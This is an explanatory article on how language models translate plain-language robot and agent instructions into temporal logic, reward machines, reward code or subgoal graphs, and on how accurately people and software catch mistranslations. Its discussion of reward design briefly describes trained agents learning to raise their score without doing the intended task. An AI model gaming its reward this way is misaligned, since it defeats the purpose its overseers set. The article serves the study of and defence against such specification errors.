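# Checking machine-translated task specifications before an agent is trained on them

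## From an instruction to a reward: the formal languages in between

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action, a program returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Writing this program is often hard, because a person who can describe a robot's job in one sentence may have no idea how to score it. In the past few years, researchers have used language models to do this work. The model turns a person's typed instruction into a formal specification, a statement of which behaviour counts as doing the task, exact enough for a computer to train or plan against.

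The specification may be a formula in temporal logic, a small automaton that assigns rewards, ordinary program code, or a graph of subgoals. Researchers often call such specifications interpretable, which implies that a person could read one and spot mistakes in it.

### The pipeline, and where a person can step in

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with all the usual steps. A person supplies a plain-language description of the task and a picture of the environment. A language model, GPT-4o in most experiments, drafts the specification. A second model acts as critic, checking the draft against a checklist and either approving it or listing changes, and the two models repeat this for several rounds. In any round a person may take the critic's place and type a correction, but this human check is optional. During training, after each action, code checks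 whether anything relevant to the task has happened, the specification converts the result into a reward, and the system adds that to the environment's own reward. Other systems end in a planner, which computes a sequence of actions that satisfies the specification, so they need no training.

Software can do part of the checking. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run each generated reward program on dummy inputs in a sandbox. If the program crashes, they prompt the model again, up to three times. This catches programs that do not run, but not mistranslations, where the specification is well formed but does not mean what the instruction meant. Mistranslations are the more common problem. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe language-model translators as strong on syntax and weak on meaning.

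Mistranslations are best caught before training, because no later step will find them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, point out that when a user has misunderstood a property, "the tool will blindly apply this property" whether or not it describes the behaviour the user wanted. A learning algorithm makes the problem worse because it searches for ways to increase the reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that reward functions are often imperfect stand-ins for the real goal, and that models frequently learn to raise the score without doing the task. The training curve doesn't reveal the error either, because it plots a reward computed from the specification itself and so rises in the same way whether the agent is mastering the right task or the wrong one.

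### One task as a temporal logic formula

For example, an agent that moves on a grid and takes one action per step might be given the instruction "fetch the key, then open the door, and never step on lava". In this example, the door is unlocked and stays open once the agent has opened it, so the environment doesn't force the agent to fetch the key first.

Temporal logic starts from atomic propositions, basic yes-or-no facts about the world. Three are enough here: *key* (the agent holds the key), *door* (the door is open) and *lava* (the agent is standing on lava). A trace records which of them hold at each step of a run. A good run might give the trace `{ }, {key}, {key}, {key, door}`. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, combines propositions with the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with four operators about time:

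- `G x`, always: x holds now and at every later step.
- `F x`, eventually: x holds now or at some later step.
- `X x`, next: x holds at the next step.
- `x U y`, until: y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before it.

The instruction then becomes

```
(¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬lava
```

The first part requires the door to stay shut until the agent has the key, and requires the agent to get the key at some point. The second part requires the door to be open sooner or later. The third bans lava throughout. The until operator, `U`, is easy to misuse. For example, `¬lava U door` bans lava only until the door opens, though it would look like a reasonable way to write the third part.

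Standard LTL describes runs that never end. Robots and game agents have runs that do end, so many systems use LTLf, which has the same syntax but is interpreted over finite traces. Most formulas mean nearly the same in both, but some do not. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a formula that requires x to be true now and, whenever x is true, requires it to be false at the next step and true again at the one after. Over infinite traces, this describes a light that blinks on every other step. No finite trace can satisfy the formula, because each x requires another x two steps later and the trace eventually ends.

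Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and clocks. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals. For a physical robot, with distances in metres, the door's angle in degrees and time in seconds, the task could read

```
(door_angle < 5) U[0,20] (dist_key < 0.1)
  ∧ F[0,60] (door_angle > 60)
  ∧ G[0,60] (dist_lava > 0.5)
```

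The robot must now reach the key within 20 seconds, have the door open within 60, and stay at least half a metre from the lava for the whole minute. The instruction contained no numbers, so the translator had to invent all of these, and a reader has more to check. STL also has a numerical reading, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks the formula.

### The task as a reward machine

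A formula separates good runs from bad ones but does not by itself assign a reward at each step, as a reward machine does. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a reward machine in *Reward Machines* as a finite automaton that, at every step, reads which propositions are true, updates its internal state, and outputs a reward. One of their examples has almost the same structure as the key task. An agent must bring coffee to an office, and the run ends without reward if it steps on a decoration. The key-and-door task needs only three states. The machine starts in u0 (no key yet), moves to u1 (the agent has had the key), and finishes in an end state.

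```
u0:  lava                 -> end, reward 0
u0:  door and not key     -> end, reward 0
u0:  key and not lava     -> u1,  reward 0
u1:  lava                 -> end, reward 0
u1:  door and not lava    -> end, reward 1
otherwise                 -> same state, reward 0
```

The reward machine's internal state serves as a memory. Whether an open door deserves a reward depends on what happened earlier, which the current grid may not show. During training, the agent therefore sees the machine's state along with the environment's state, and ordinary learning algorithms work on the two together. Software can also compile an LTLf formula into an automaton, which is then easy to convert into a reward machine.

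The reward machine receives information about the grid only through a labelling function, the code or model that decides which propositions hold. Toro Icarte and colleagues define this function as taking the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returning the set of true propositions. The labels must retain enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) spells out. For example, a reward machine cannot forbid stepping on lava if no proposition distinguishes lava from floor.

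So a word like *door* is defined outside the part that a person is most likely to read. In the labelling code that GPT-4o wrote for DoorKey, a standard grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the door test checks every cell and returns true if any door is open. This is correct in DoorKey, which has only one door. In a building with two doors, the same code would accept the wrong one, and the machine's diagram would look the same.

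### The task as reward code, and reward shaping

Reward code computes the reward directly, without an automaton. The version below simplifies the interface that Wang and colleagues give their language model. In this interface, the program receives facts about the current step (`info`) and a small memory that lasts for one episode (`state`). The memory's stage is initially set to "start".

```python
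def reward_fn(info, state):
    if info["on_lava"]:
        state["stage"] = "failed"
    if state["stage"] == "start" and info["has_key"] and not info["door_open"]:
        state["stage"] = "has key"
        return 0.2, state
    if state["stage"] == "has key" and info["door_open"]:
        state["stage"] = "done"
        return 1.0, state
    return 0.0, state
```

This code expresses the same reward machine, but adds a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key. Generated code contains many such bonuses because an agent that moves at random may never open the door while holding the key, in which case it never receives the reward of 1.0.

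Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning goes by the name of reward shaping, and the danger is that the extra reward changes which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this. Choose any bounded function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising each state is, and add the discounted change in potential to the original reward r:

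```
r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)
```

Here s is the state before action a, s' is the state after it, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. If runs end, Φ must be zero at the end. The best policies therefore stay the same for every choice of Φ. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's progress scores as Φ and conclude that bad scores can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal. In a three-state test they tried potentials up to twenty times the size of the real reward, and the best policy did not change. The 0.2 bonus in the code above has no such guarantee. Under a proper potential of 0.2 for having the key, the agent would gain a little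 under 0.2 at the pickup, lose a small amount on each step after that, and lose the rest at the end. The code instead lets the agent keep the bonus, and Wang and colleagues warn that even a bonus given only once can change which runs an agent prefers. The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policies for the original reward r, even if r encodes the wrong task.

### The task as a subgoal graph

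A subgoal graph is the least formal of the four. Its nodes are the steps of the task, written in words, and its arrows give their order, as in *fetch the key* → *open the door*. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model is given the graph as text and generates plans of three subgoals each for an agent in a Minecraft-like game.

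Arrows mean different things in different systems, and a checker who assumes the wrong meaning will misread the whole graph. In *GraphThink* (2026), an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second *can* follow the first. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that the second *requires* the first. The latter system finds the arrows by asking a language model the same question several times and recording how often it gives each answer.

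The drawing lacks two things that the other forms contain. The first is the ban on lava. A ban is not a step, so it has no node, and it is lost unless someone attaches it to every step as a side condition. The second is a test for when a step is finished, which serves the same purpose as a labelling function. Hounwanou and colleagues list three ways to provide this test: signals from the environment, a trained classifier, or a question to a language model.

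### The same mistranslation in all four forms

Now suppose the translator loses the order of key and door.

| Form | Faithful version | Order lost |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | `(¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬lava` | `F (key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava` |
| Reward machine | second line ends the run if the door opens before the agent has the key | second line missing |
| Reward code | line four includes `not info["door_open"]` | that test missing |
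| Subgoal graph | *fetch the key* → *open the door* | two nodes, no arrow |

The faulty formula allows the agent to open the door before picking up the key, because *door* means only that the door is open, and a door opened earlier is still open when the agent picks up the key. The trace `{door}, {door, key}` therefore satisfies the faulty formula but violates the faithful one. The error is easy to miss because the formula reads as "eventually the key, and from then on eventually the door", which sounds like the instruction. The faulty machine and the faulty code also allow the wrong order, even though the machine's diagram runs from key to door. Of the four, the faulty graph is the easiest to catch, because its arrow is missing. But even a graph with the arrow fails to enforce the order if its test for *open the door* only checks whether the door is open.

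This kind of slip is realistic. GPT-4o's machine for DoorKey has no transition for a door that opens early, which does no harm there because the agent can't unlock the door without the key. Saha and colleagues found the same looseness in the data that researchers use to score translators. One of their examples is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. The reference formula allows a visit to AP2 before AP1. They argue that the writer probably meant "first" to forbid this, which does seem the natural reading, but the sentence alone does not settle it.

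Whether the error shows up in behaviour depends on the map. If the key is closer than the door, the quickest way to the reward is also the right one, and the trained agent appears to behave correctly. If the door is on the way to the key, the agent will open the door first. A single well-chosen trace can expose such a difference when rereading the formula might not. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the example of a delivery robot that should drop off each object before picking up another. A similar but incorrect formula requires only that some delivery follow every pickup. The trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies this formula but violates the intended rule.

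### What a check has to establish

An agent that opens the door first satisfies the faulty formula. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether behaviour meets the specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification meets the person's intent. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, take this distinction from the IEEE's software standard. Computers can do much of the verification, though how much computation this takes depends on the formal language. Validation needs someone who knows the intent. Hurley and colleagues give a usable test for it: a specification is invalid if some behaviour satisfies it but violates what the user wanted, as the door-first run does. Finding one such run is enough to reject a specification, but approving one requires being confident that no such run exists.

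Three percentages measure how well translation and checking work, and they are easy to confuse. Translation accuracy is the share of machine-produced specifications that match a reference. The comparison should ignore differences in how a formula is written, so *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one. Translation accuracy is only as reliable as the references, as the dispute over "first" shows. Inspection accuracy is the share of all specifications, correct or not, that a human checker judges correctly. Detection rate is the share of wrong specifications that the checker recognises as wrong.

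Suppose a model translates 100 instructions and gets 80 right. A checker who approves everything scores 80% on inspection accuracy with a detection rate of zero, and all 20 mistranslations go into training. This is the extreme case of affirmation bias, the tendency to call a specification valid whether or not it is. If every rejected specification gets a correct replacement, the share of wrong specifications that reach training is

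```
(1 − translation accuracy) × (1 − detection rate)
```

A detection rate of 50% would reduce the 20 to 10. The formula does not include inspection accuracy, the main figure Hurley and colleagues report for their own experiment. They found an accuracy of 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

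## How often language models mistranslate commands into temporal logic

Translation accuracy, the first term in that formula, ranges from under 10% to over 99% in published tests, mostly because the tests differ. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, November 2026) tested two large commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on three sets of English sentences. The models translated 73% to 97% of the sentences into correct LTL, depending on the set. They mistranslated about one in four sentences with complicated nesting and about one in thirty commands for a robot with a fixed list of places and actions.

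### Lifting, translating and grounding

Many translators split the work into three steps. For the instruction "fetch the key, then open the door, and never step on lava", they would go as follows:

1. **Lifting.** A model finds the phrases that stand for atomic propositions and replaces them with placeholders: "prop_1, then prop_2, and never prop_3".
2. **Translation.** A second model turns this simpler sentence into a formula, `(¬prop_2 U prop_1) ∧ F prop_2 ∧ G ¬prop_3`.
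3. **Grounding.** The system matches each placeholder to a name that the robot's software knows, here *key*, *door* and *lava*, and puts the names into the formula.

The steps are split because sentences with placeholders look much the same in a warehouse as on a road, so the translation model needs fewer examples from each new setting. But each step can fail separately. If the lifting model treats "never step on lava" as a single phrase, the placeholder replaces the word "never" too, and the translation step doesn't receive the ban. If grounding fails, the formula has the right structure but refers to the wrong door. Even when the name is correct, the labelling function behind it may still be wrong, and accuracy tests won't detect this because they compare names and formulas, not the code that decides when a proposition holds.

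Most of the measurements concern LTL. An STL translator can fail in all the same ways, and it can also get the thresholds and deadlines wrong.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score is exact match, which compares the text of the output with that of the reference. It is too strict because it marks `G ¬lava ∧ F door` wrong when the reference is `F door ∧ G ¬lava`, even though the two formulas mean the same thing.

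Checking logical equivalence avoids this problem. A program such as Spot, a widely used library for temporal logic, looks for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If no such trace exists in either direction, the formulas are equivalent. This is the best of the automatic scores, but it gives zero both to a formula with a harmless mistake and to one that sends the robot into the lava.

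A third option is to run the formula on sample traces and check that it accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. This needs no reference formula, but it misses any error that the samples don't expose. For example, say the good trace is `{ }, {key}, {key, door}` and the bad trace is one where the agent takes the key but never opens the door. The faulty formula `F (key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava` classifies both correctly, so it passes the test even though it lets the agent open the door before taking the key.

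Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, graded by hand instead. They collected 450 formulas that six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for 15 requirements from real software documents. They wrote their own formula for each requirement but used it only as a guide, since loosely worded requirements often have several acceptable translations. One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Having several attempts helps users only if they can tell which one is right.

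### Near-perfect scores on familiar sentences

The systems that established the usual approach date from 2023. NL2TL used GPT-3.5 for lifting and a small fine-tuned model, T5, for translation. Lang2LTL used a similar pipeline for robot commands that mention landmarks. nl2spec prompted a language model to show which part of the sentence produced each part of the formula, so that a user could correct the parts individually. Jiayi Pan, Glen Chou and Dmitry Berenson trained a translator largely on sentences generated by a language model, and reported 75% accuracy with very little human-labelled data.

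By 2025, accuracy on the older benchmarks was close to 100%. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system that was trained on 2,000 examples and scored 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.1% on three standard datasets of robot commands. These datasets contain thousands of sentences but few distinct formulas. The smallest, Cleanup World, has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas once placeholders replace the propositions.

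Accuracy falls without this familiarity. In the same paper, English and colleagues trained GraFT on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, and its accuracy fell to 63.2%, 41.1% or 21.2%, depending on which dataset they left out. NL2TL did worse in all three cases. A user whose commands differ from the training data should expect accuracy closer to these figures than to 99%, at least from a small fine-tuned model.

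The older benchmarks also largely skip grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench to test it in three settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. The researchers started with 43 pairs of sentence and formula and filled their placeholders with actions and objects from each setting, often under unusual names. In one warehouse example, "the glass for alcoholic beverage" must become *wine_glass* and "the long chair" *bench*. The search-and-rescue robot has an action called *avoid*, which a translator can easily confuse with the operators for "never". Each example includes correct answers for every step, along with one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

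Given sentences with the correct placeholders, NL2TL's translation model got 100% right in all three settings. Grounding was much less accurate. English and colleagues tried three GPT models with two kinds of prompt, and the best combination matched every proposition in a sentence correctly 68.6% of the time in search and rescue, 51.4% with the traffic lights, and 13.0% in the warehouse. With the best available component at each step, the full NL2TL pipeline scored 54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2%, respectively. The models were old or small even then (the strongest was GPT-4.1-mini), and newer ones would probably be better at matching a phrase like "long chair" to "bench". Still, a pipeline can fail about half the time even when one of its steps scores 100%.

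English and colleagues report nine end-to-end scores, for three pipelines in three settings. Eight are identical to the share of formulas that classified both sample traces correctly, so they probably measure trace classification. In the warehouse setting, 46.2% of formulas passed this trace test, although no prompt had completely grounded more than 13.0% of the sentences. Either the two tests graded grounding differently, or many formulas passed despite containing a wrong proposition. If wrong formulas passed, the true end-to-end accuracy is lower than the published one.

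### Errors that a parser catches, and errors that it doesn't

Some bad translations are easy to catch because they aren't valid formulas. For example, a bracket is missing, or two propositions have no operator between them. A parser, the program that reads a formula's structure, rejects these immediately. Developers can also prevent them with grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes a formula one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, which for a T5 model means about 32,000. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a program that tracks the unfinished formula and gives a score of minus infinity to every token the grammar doesn't allow next, so the finished formula is always well formed. After `F (door ∧`, for instance, the model can't choose a closing bracket. In GraFT, this restriction leaves between 1 and 20 options per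 step.

English and colleagues apply the same filter during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid illegal tokens. This raises accuracy when examples are scarce. But the filter does not use the instruction, so it lets through any legal formula, including `F lava`.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how many errors remain after this kind of filtering. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on requirements from thirteen fields, from aerospace to home automation, some with formulas nested more than a dozen levels deep. Their system uses grammar constraints, a program that repairs malformed output, and Spot to reject formulas that either no trace or every trace satisfies. The system's outputs were well formed 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o, given five examples in its prompt, scored 78.2% and 14.7% on the same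 measures.

These models are well behind today's, and the test is unusually hard, so the 27.8% accuracy is a poor guide to how current models perform. The share of errors that the checks caught is more informative. Quansah and Bonnah report that parsing and the two Spot checks caught 28.4% of the wrong translations and missed the other 71.6%. Their other figures imply that the checks missed even more. If 86.2% of all outputs passed the checks and 27.8% were correct, then 58.4% were wrong and passed, which is about four in five of the errors.

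Automatic repair makes the remaining errors harder to spot because it removes parse failures, which are a useful sign that a sentence is too hard for the model. When an output failed a check, the program tried small edits to make it pass, and this worked 87.3% of the time. Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that had needed no repair.

Newer models rarely produce malformed formulas. The errors Newcomb and Ochoa found in their 450 formulas included 32 cases of missing content, 29 of wrong propositions, 18 of a missing temporal operator, and 2 of bad syntax. Someone checking a current model's output can therefore expect nearly every wrong formula to be well-formed.

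As for where the mistakes sit, Quansah and Bonnah went through 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed every check:

| Kind of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Scope: an operator applies to the wrong part of the formula | 41% |
| Wrong temporal operator | 28% |
| Missing, wrong or invented proposition | 17% |
| Proposition tied to the wrong thing in the domain | 9% |
| Other | 5% |

A typical scope error turns `p U (q → r)` into `(p U q) → r`, where the arrow means "implies". Only the brackets have moved. The most common operator error confuses "until" with "weak until", which doesn't require the second event to happen. With "weak until" in the key task, an agent could satisfy the first part of the formula by leaving the door shut forever and never fetching the key.

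Propositions account for a larger share of the errors in Newcomb and Ochoa's count than in this one. This is probably because their requirements came from real documents with no list of propositions, so the models had to invent them. Quansah and Bonnah supplied definitions with every sentence, and their system's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 19.3% without them. They also found that general-purpose models often used names that weren't in the list, even when the prompt included the definitions. Lifting can also damage the sentence. English and colleagues describe a GPT model that dropped the word "eventually" while inserting placeholders, apparently because the sentence read more naturally without it.

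### A translator with a guarantee

If some mistranslations are unavoidable, a system could ask for help when one is likely. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, built a translator that does this and proved that its formula is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user chooses. If the user accepts a 5% error rate, for example, that probability is at least 95%. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that decides how many candidate answers to keep based on a model's past performance.

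The translator builds the formula one symbol at a time, where a symbol is an operator or a proposition. At each step, it asks a language model ten times for the next symbol and records how often each answer comes up. A symbol that appears in seven of ten answers has a share of 0.7. Language models can be consistently wrong, so the raw shares are not trustworthy as probabilities. The calibration works as follows:

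1. The developers collect commands with known correct formulas, 200 in the experiments. They walk through each formula, always with the correct symbols so far, and record the share of the correct next symbol in the answers of two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. For each command they keep only the lowest share across all steps and both models.
2. They set a threshold such that at least 191 of the 200 commands have a lowest share at or above it. (For 95%, the formula is 201 × 0.95, rounded up.)
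3. For a new command, the translator keeps every symbol whose share in GPT-4o's answers reaches the threshold. If exactly one symbol remains, it goes into the formula.
4. If several remain, the translator puts the same question to DeepSeek and keeps only the symbols that both models support. If this leaves one, it goes into the formula. If it leaves several, a person chooses.
5. If no symbol remains, or the person finds that none of the options is right, translation stops and counts as a failure.

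The proof assumes that the new command comes from the same source as the 200, so its lowest share is equally likely to have any rank among all 201. It therefore has at least a 191 in 201 chance, just over 95%, of reaching the threshold. When it does, the correct symbol is among the candidates at every step, so the translator either takes it directly or offers it to the person.

The 95% guarantee is an average over commands from one source, here a set of 1,000 instructions for a delivery robot, so long commands may fail much more often than short ones. It also doesn't measure how likely the particular formula in front of the user is to be correct. A formula counts as correct if it is equivalent to what the people who prepared the calibration data had in mind. One of their commands tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass, and Sundarsingh and colleagues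 note that the "while" has two reasonable readings with different formulas. They chose one, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who meant the other.

The theorem also assumes that the person always picks the right symbol when asked. The person may have to choose between `F` and `G` in the middle of an unfinished formula, which requires the expertise that translators are supposed to make unnecessary. If people choose wrongly, the true success rate could fall below 95% without contradicting the theorem.

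In tests on commands from the same source, the method did what it promised:

| Target | Correct, same kind of command | Commands where a person had to help | Correct, new kinds of command | Commands where a person had to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

Each row is based on ten rounds of 20 test commands, so differences of half a point mean little. The second model greatly reduces how many questions the user has to answer. Without it, a person had to help with 30% to 36.5% of commands. On 182 commands from the same source, GPT-4o with no safeguards translated 87.4% correctly, Lang2LTL 82.9%, and nl2spec 73.2%. However, nl2spec was designed around user corrections, which Sundarsingh and colleagues switched off.

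Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the calibration from the delivery robot and tested three other kinds of task: sending messages, interacting with people, and exploring (right half of the table). At the 95% target, failures rose from about 6% to about 20%, but only 3.5% of commands triggered a request for human help. So the absence of a request is weak evidence that a translation is right, especially on a new kind of task.

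### Answering questions instead of writing formulas

Schön and colleagues at ETH Zürich translate commands without generating text. A specialist writes a list of questions for each robot in advance, and a small classifier with 421 million parameters answers all of them in one run by picking from fixed lists. Four questions are enough for "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2": whether the robot must visit a place, which one, whether it must avoid a place, and which one. A fixed program then assembles the answers into `F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2`.

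Nested commands need a different method, because no fixed list can cover every combination. One example is a rule that, each time the robot is at street 5, it must keep away from parking lot 2 until it has been to house 4. A second version of the translator builds the formula from the outside in, asking at each open position which symbol belongs there. It selects `G` first, then the implication, then the two sides of the implication, and so on down, until it has

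```
G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))
```

A wrong choice near the top carries over to everything beneath it.

Both versions always produce well-formed formulas, but those formulas can still be incorrect. Schön and colleagues split accuracy into two factors: the chance that the translator can express the intended formula, and the chance that it picks the right answers when it can. For the delivery-robot commands of Sundarsingh and colleagues, the question list could express 674 of 678 reference formulas, so nearly all the errors on that benchmark come from wrong answers, and a longer list of questions would help little.

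The table gives the percentage of outputs that were logically equivalent to the reference.

| Translator | Delivery robot | Unseen nesting | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Question-answering translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best local language model without fine-tuning | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

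On the mine rover, the small classifier comes within two points of the commercial models. The classifier's designers defined all of this robot's commands themselves, with 36 propositions and eleven families of patterns. The second column uses 1,992 sentences whose formulas are nested in a way that never occurs in the training data. Every translator scores much lower on these than on the delivery-robot commands. When Schön and colleagues trained their classifier without extra synthetic sentences, it scored 44.1%, and in one run 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. This agrees with Quansah and Bonnah's finding that scope is the largest source of hidden errors.

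The answers may also be easier to check than the formula. Most people could confirm "Is there a place the robot must never enter? Yes, parking lot 2" without knowing what `G ¬` means. Schön and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and energy use, but did not test this on users. Checking the answers this way would work only for the version with a fixed list, since the nested version's questions are about positions in a formula.

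### When the reference is wrong

All of these percentages treat the reference formulas as correct, but many are wrong. The most thorough audit comes from work on first-order logic, which describes objects and their properties with "every" and "some" but has no operators for time. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked two datasets that researchers commonly use to test translation from English into this logic. Two reviewers trained in logic split 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries between them, then checked each other's half. They found wrong reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries, and most of these formulas were well formed. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries ambiguous, meaning that at least two formulas with different meanings were defensible.

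Correcting the reference translations raised the scores of all three models that Brunello and colleagues tested. The strongest, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Part of the gain may come from the predicate names the models had to use, which the reviewers cleaned up along with the formulas. Gemma scored 93.9% on the unambiguous MALLS sentences.

Incorrect reference formulas can also hide a model's errors. Only 58 of the 100 original MALLS formulas were correct, yet Gemma matched 66 of them, so at least eight of its matches were to formulas that the reviewers rejected. GPT-4 generated the MALLS pairs, and two language models may well mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

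These rates don't transfer directly to temporal logic, but the same faults exist there. Saha and colleagues examined four datasets of English sentences with LTL formulas and found incorrect references, ambiguous sentences, formulas that are trivially true or false, and test items that also occur in the training data. The repeated test items inflate scores, while the incorrect references and ambiguous sentences mostly lower them. Examples in published papers can also be wrong. For "Never pick up crate 8", Sundarsingh and colleagues give the formula `G ¬crate_8`. Under their naming rules, *crate_8* means that the robot is near the crate and *p_crate_8* means that it picks the crate up, so the formula bans the robot from approaching the crate. English and colleagues translate "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as `F (red_room ∧ F green_room)`. Unless *green_room* means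 that the box is in that room, a robot can satisfy the formula while leaving the box behind.

Such faults may explain part of the remaining gap on the delivery-robot commands, a dataset in which Schön and colleagues also found typos and inconsistent names. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91.0% on these commands, only a few points above the 87.4% that Sundarsingh and colleagues measured for the much older GPT-4o, using a different sample and grading by hand. Some of the 9% of Opus's translations marked wrong may be correct but disagree with a bad reference, though nobody has published an audit showing how many.

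Language models can help find incorrect reference formulas. Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. By reviewing the flagged entries first, Brunello and colleagues could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after checking fewer than 20% of its entries, whereas an unguided review would have to cover more than 76%.

MALLS includes a test set of 1,000 pairs that its creators said humans had checked. Brunello and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs, and 39 still had a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

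## What trained readers get wrong in temporal logic formulas

A person has to read a formula correctly to catch a mistranslation. Greenman and colleagues spent two years testing how well people with some training in LTL read formulas. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them. Their nearly 1,800 answers yielded a first list of likely misconceptions. Three more groups then answered versions of the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions: 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before (most worked in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of software), and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.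 The questions were about simple things that are on or off, such as the red, green and blue lights on a panel.

The three tasks were translating a formula into English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and deciding whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The table shows how often participants were wrong.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
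| Reading (LTL to English) | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing (English to LTL) | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Matching a trace to a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Greenman and colleagues published the first two rows as percentages. The third row is based on their counts of classified errors, so the true rates may be a little higher. They picked tricky questions, so the table probably overstates how often people misread an ordinary short formula. But all the formulas were short, and a specification for a real robot may contain dozens of operators.

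### Until

The formula `red U blue` requires blue to come on at some point, but many people think red can stay on forever without blue ever coming on. About half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers. One wrong translation of `(red U blue) ∧ G red` was "Red is always on", which omits blue.

These readers take "until" to mean "weak until". Quansah and Bonnah found that language models confuse these two operators more often than any other pair. A person who thinks the two mean the same thing can't catch the error when a model swaps them.

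Other readers think `red U blue` requires red to go off when blue comes on. The trace `{red}, {red, blue}` satisfies the formula but not their version of it. Greenman and colleagues report in their slides on the study that these readers said nothing could satisfy `(red U blue) ∧ G red`. Everyday English encourages this reading. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, compares "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". The second sentence suggests that the motor stops on arrival, which a formula has to include explicitly, as in `motor U (¬motor ∧ destination)`. If a translator wrote `motor U destination`, the formula would allow the motor to keep running after arrival, and a reader with this misconception would probably approve it.

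### An "always" that isn't there

Without a temporal operator, an LTL formula applies only to the first step of a trace. So `¬lava` bans lava only at the first step, and the trace `{ }, {lava}` satisfies it. Banning lava at every step requires `G ¬lava`.

People tend to leave out the `G` when they write formulas and to imagine one when they read them. For example, `red → X X X red` means that if red is on at the first step, it is also on three steps later. Four of the 11 students who thought aloud read it as a rule about every step, as did four researchers, though each researcher saw only three of the five reading questions. In the trace `{ }, {red}, { }`, where the last step repeats forever, the formula holds because red is off at the first step. The every-step rule fails because red is on at the second step and off three steps later.

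These two habits make checking less reliable. If a translator drops an "always", the reader may supply it without noticing and approve the formula.

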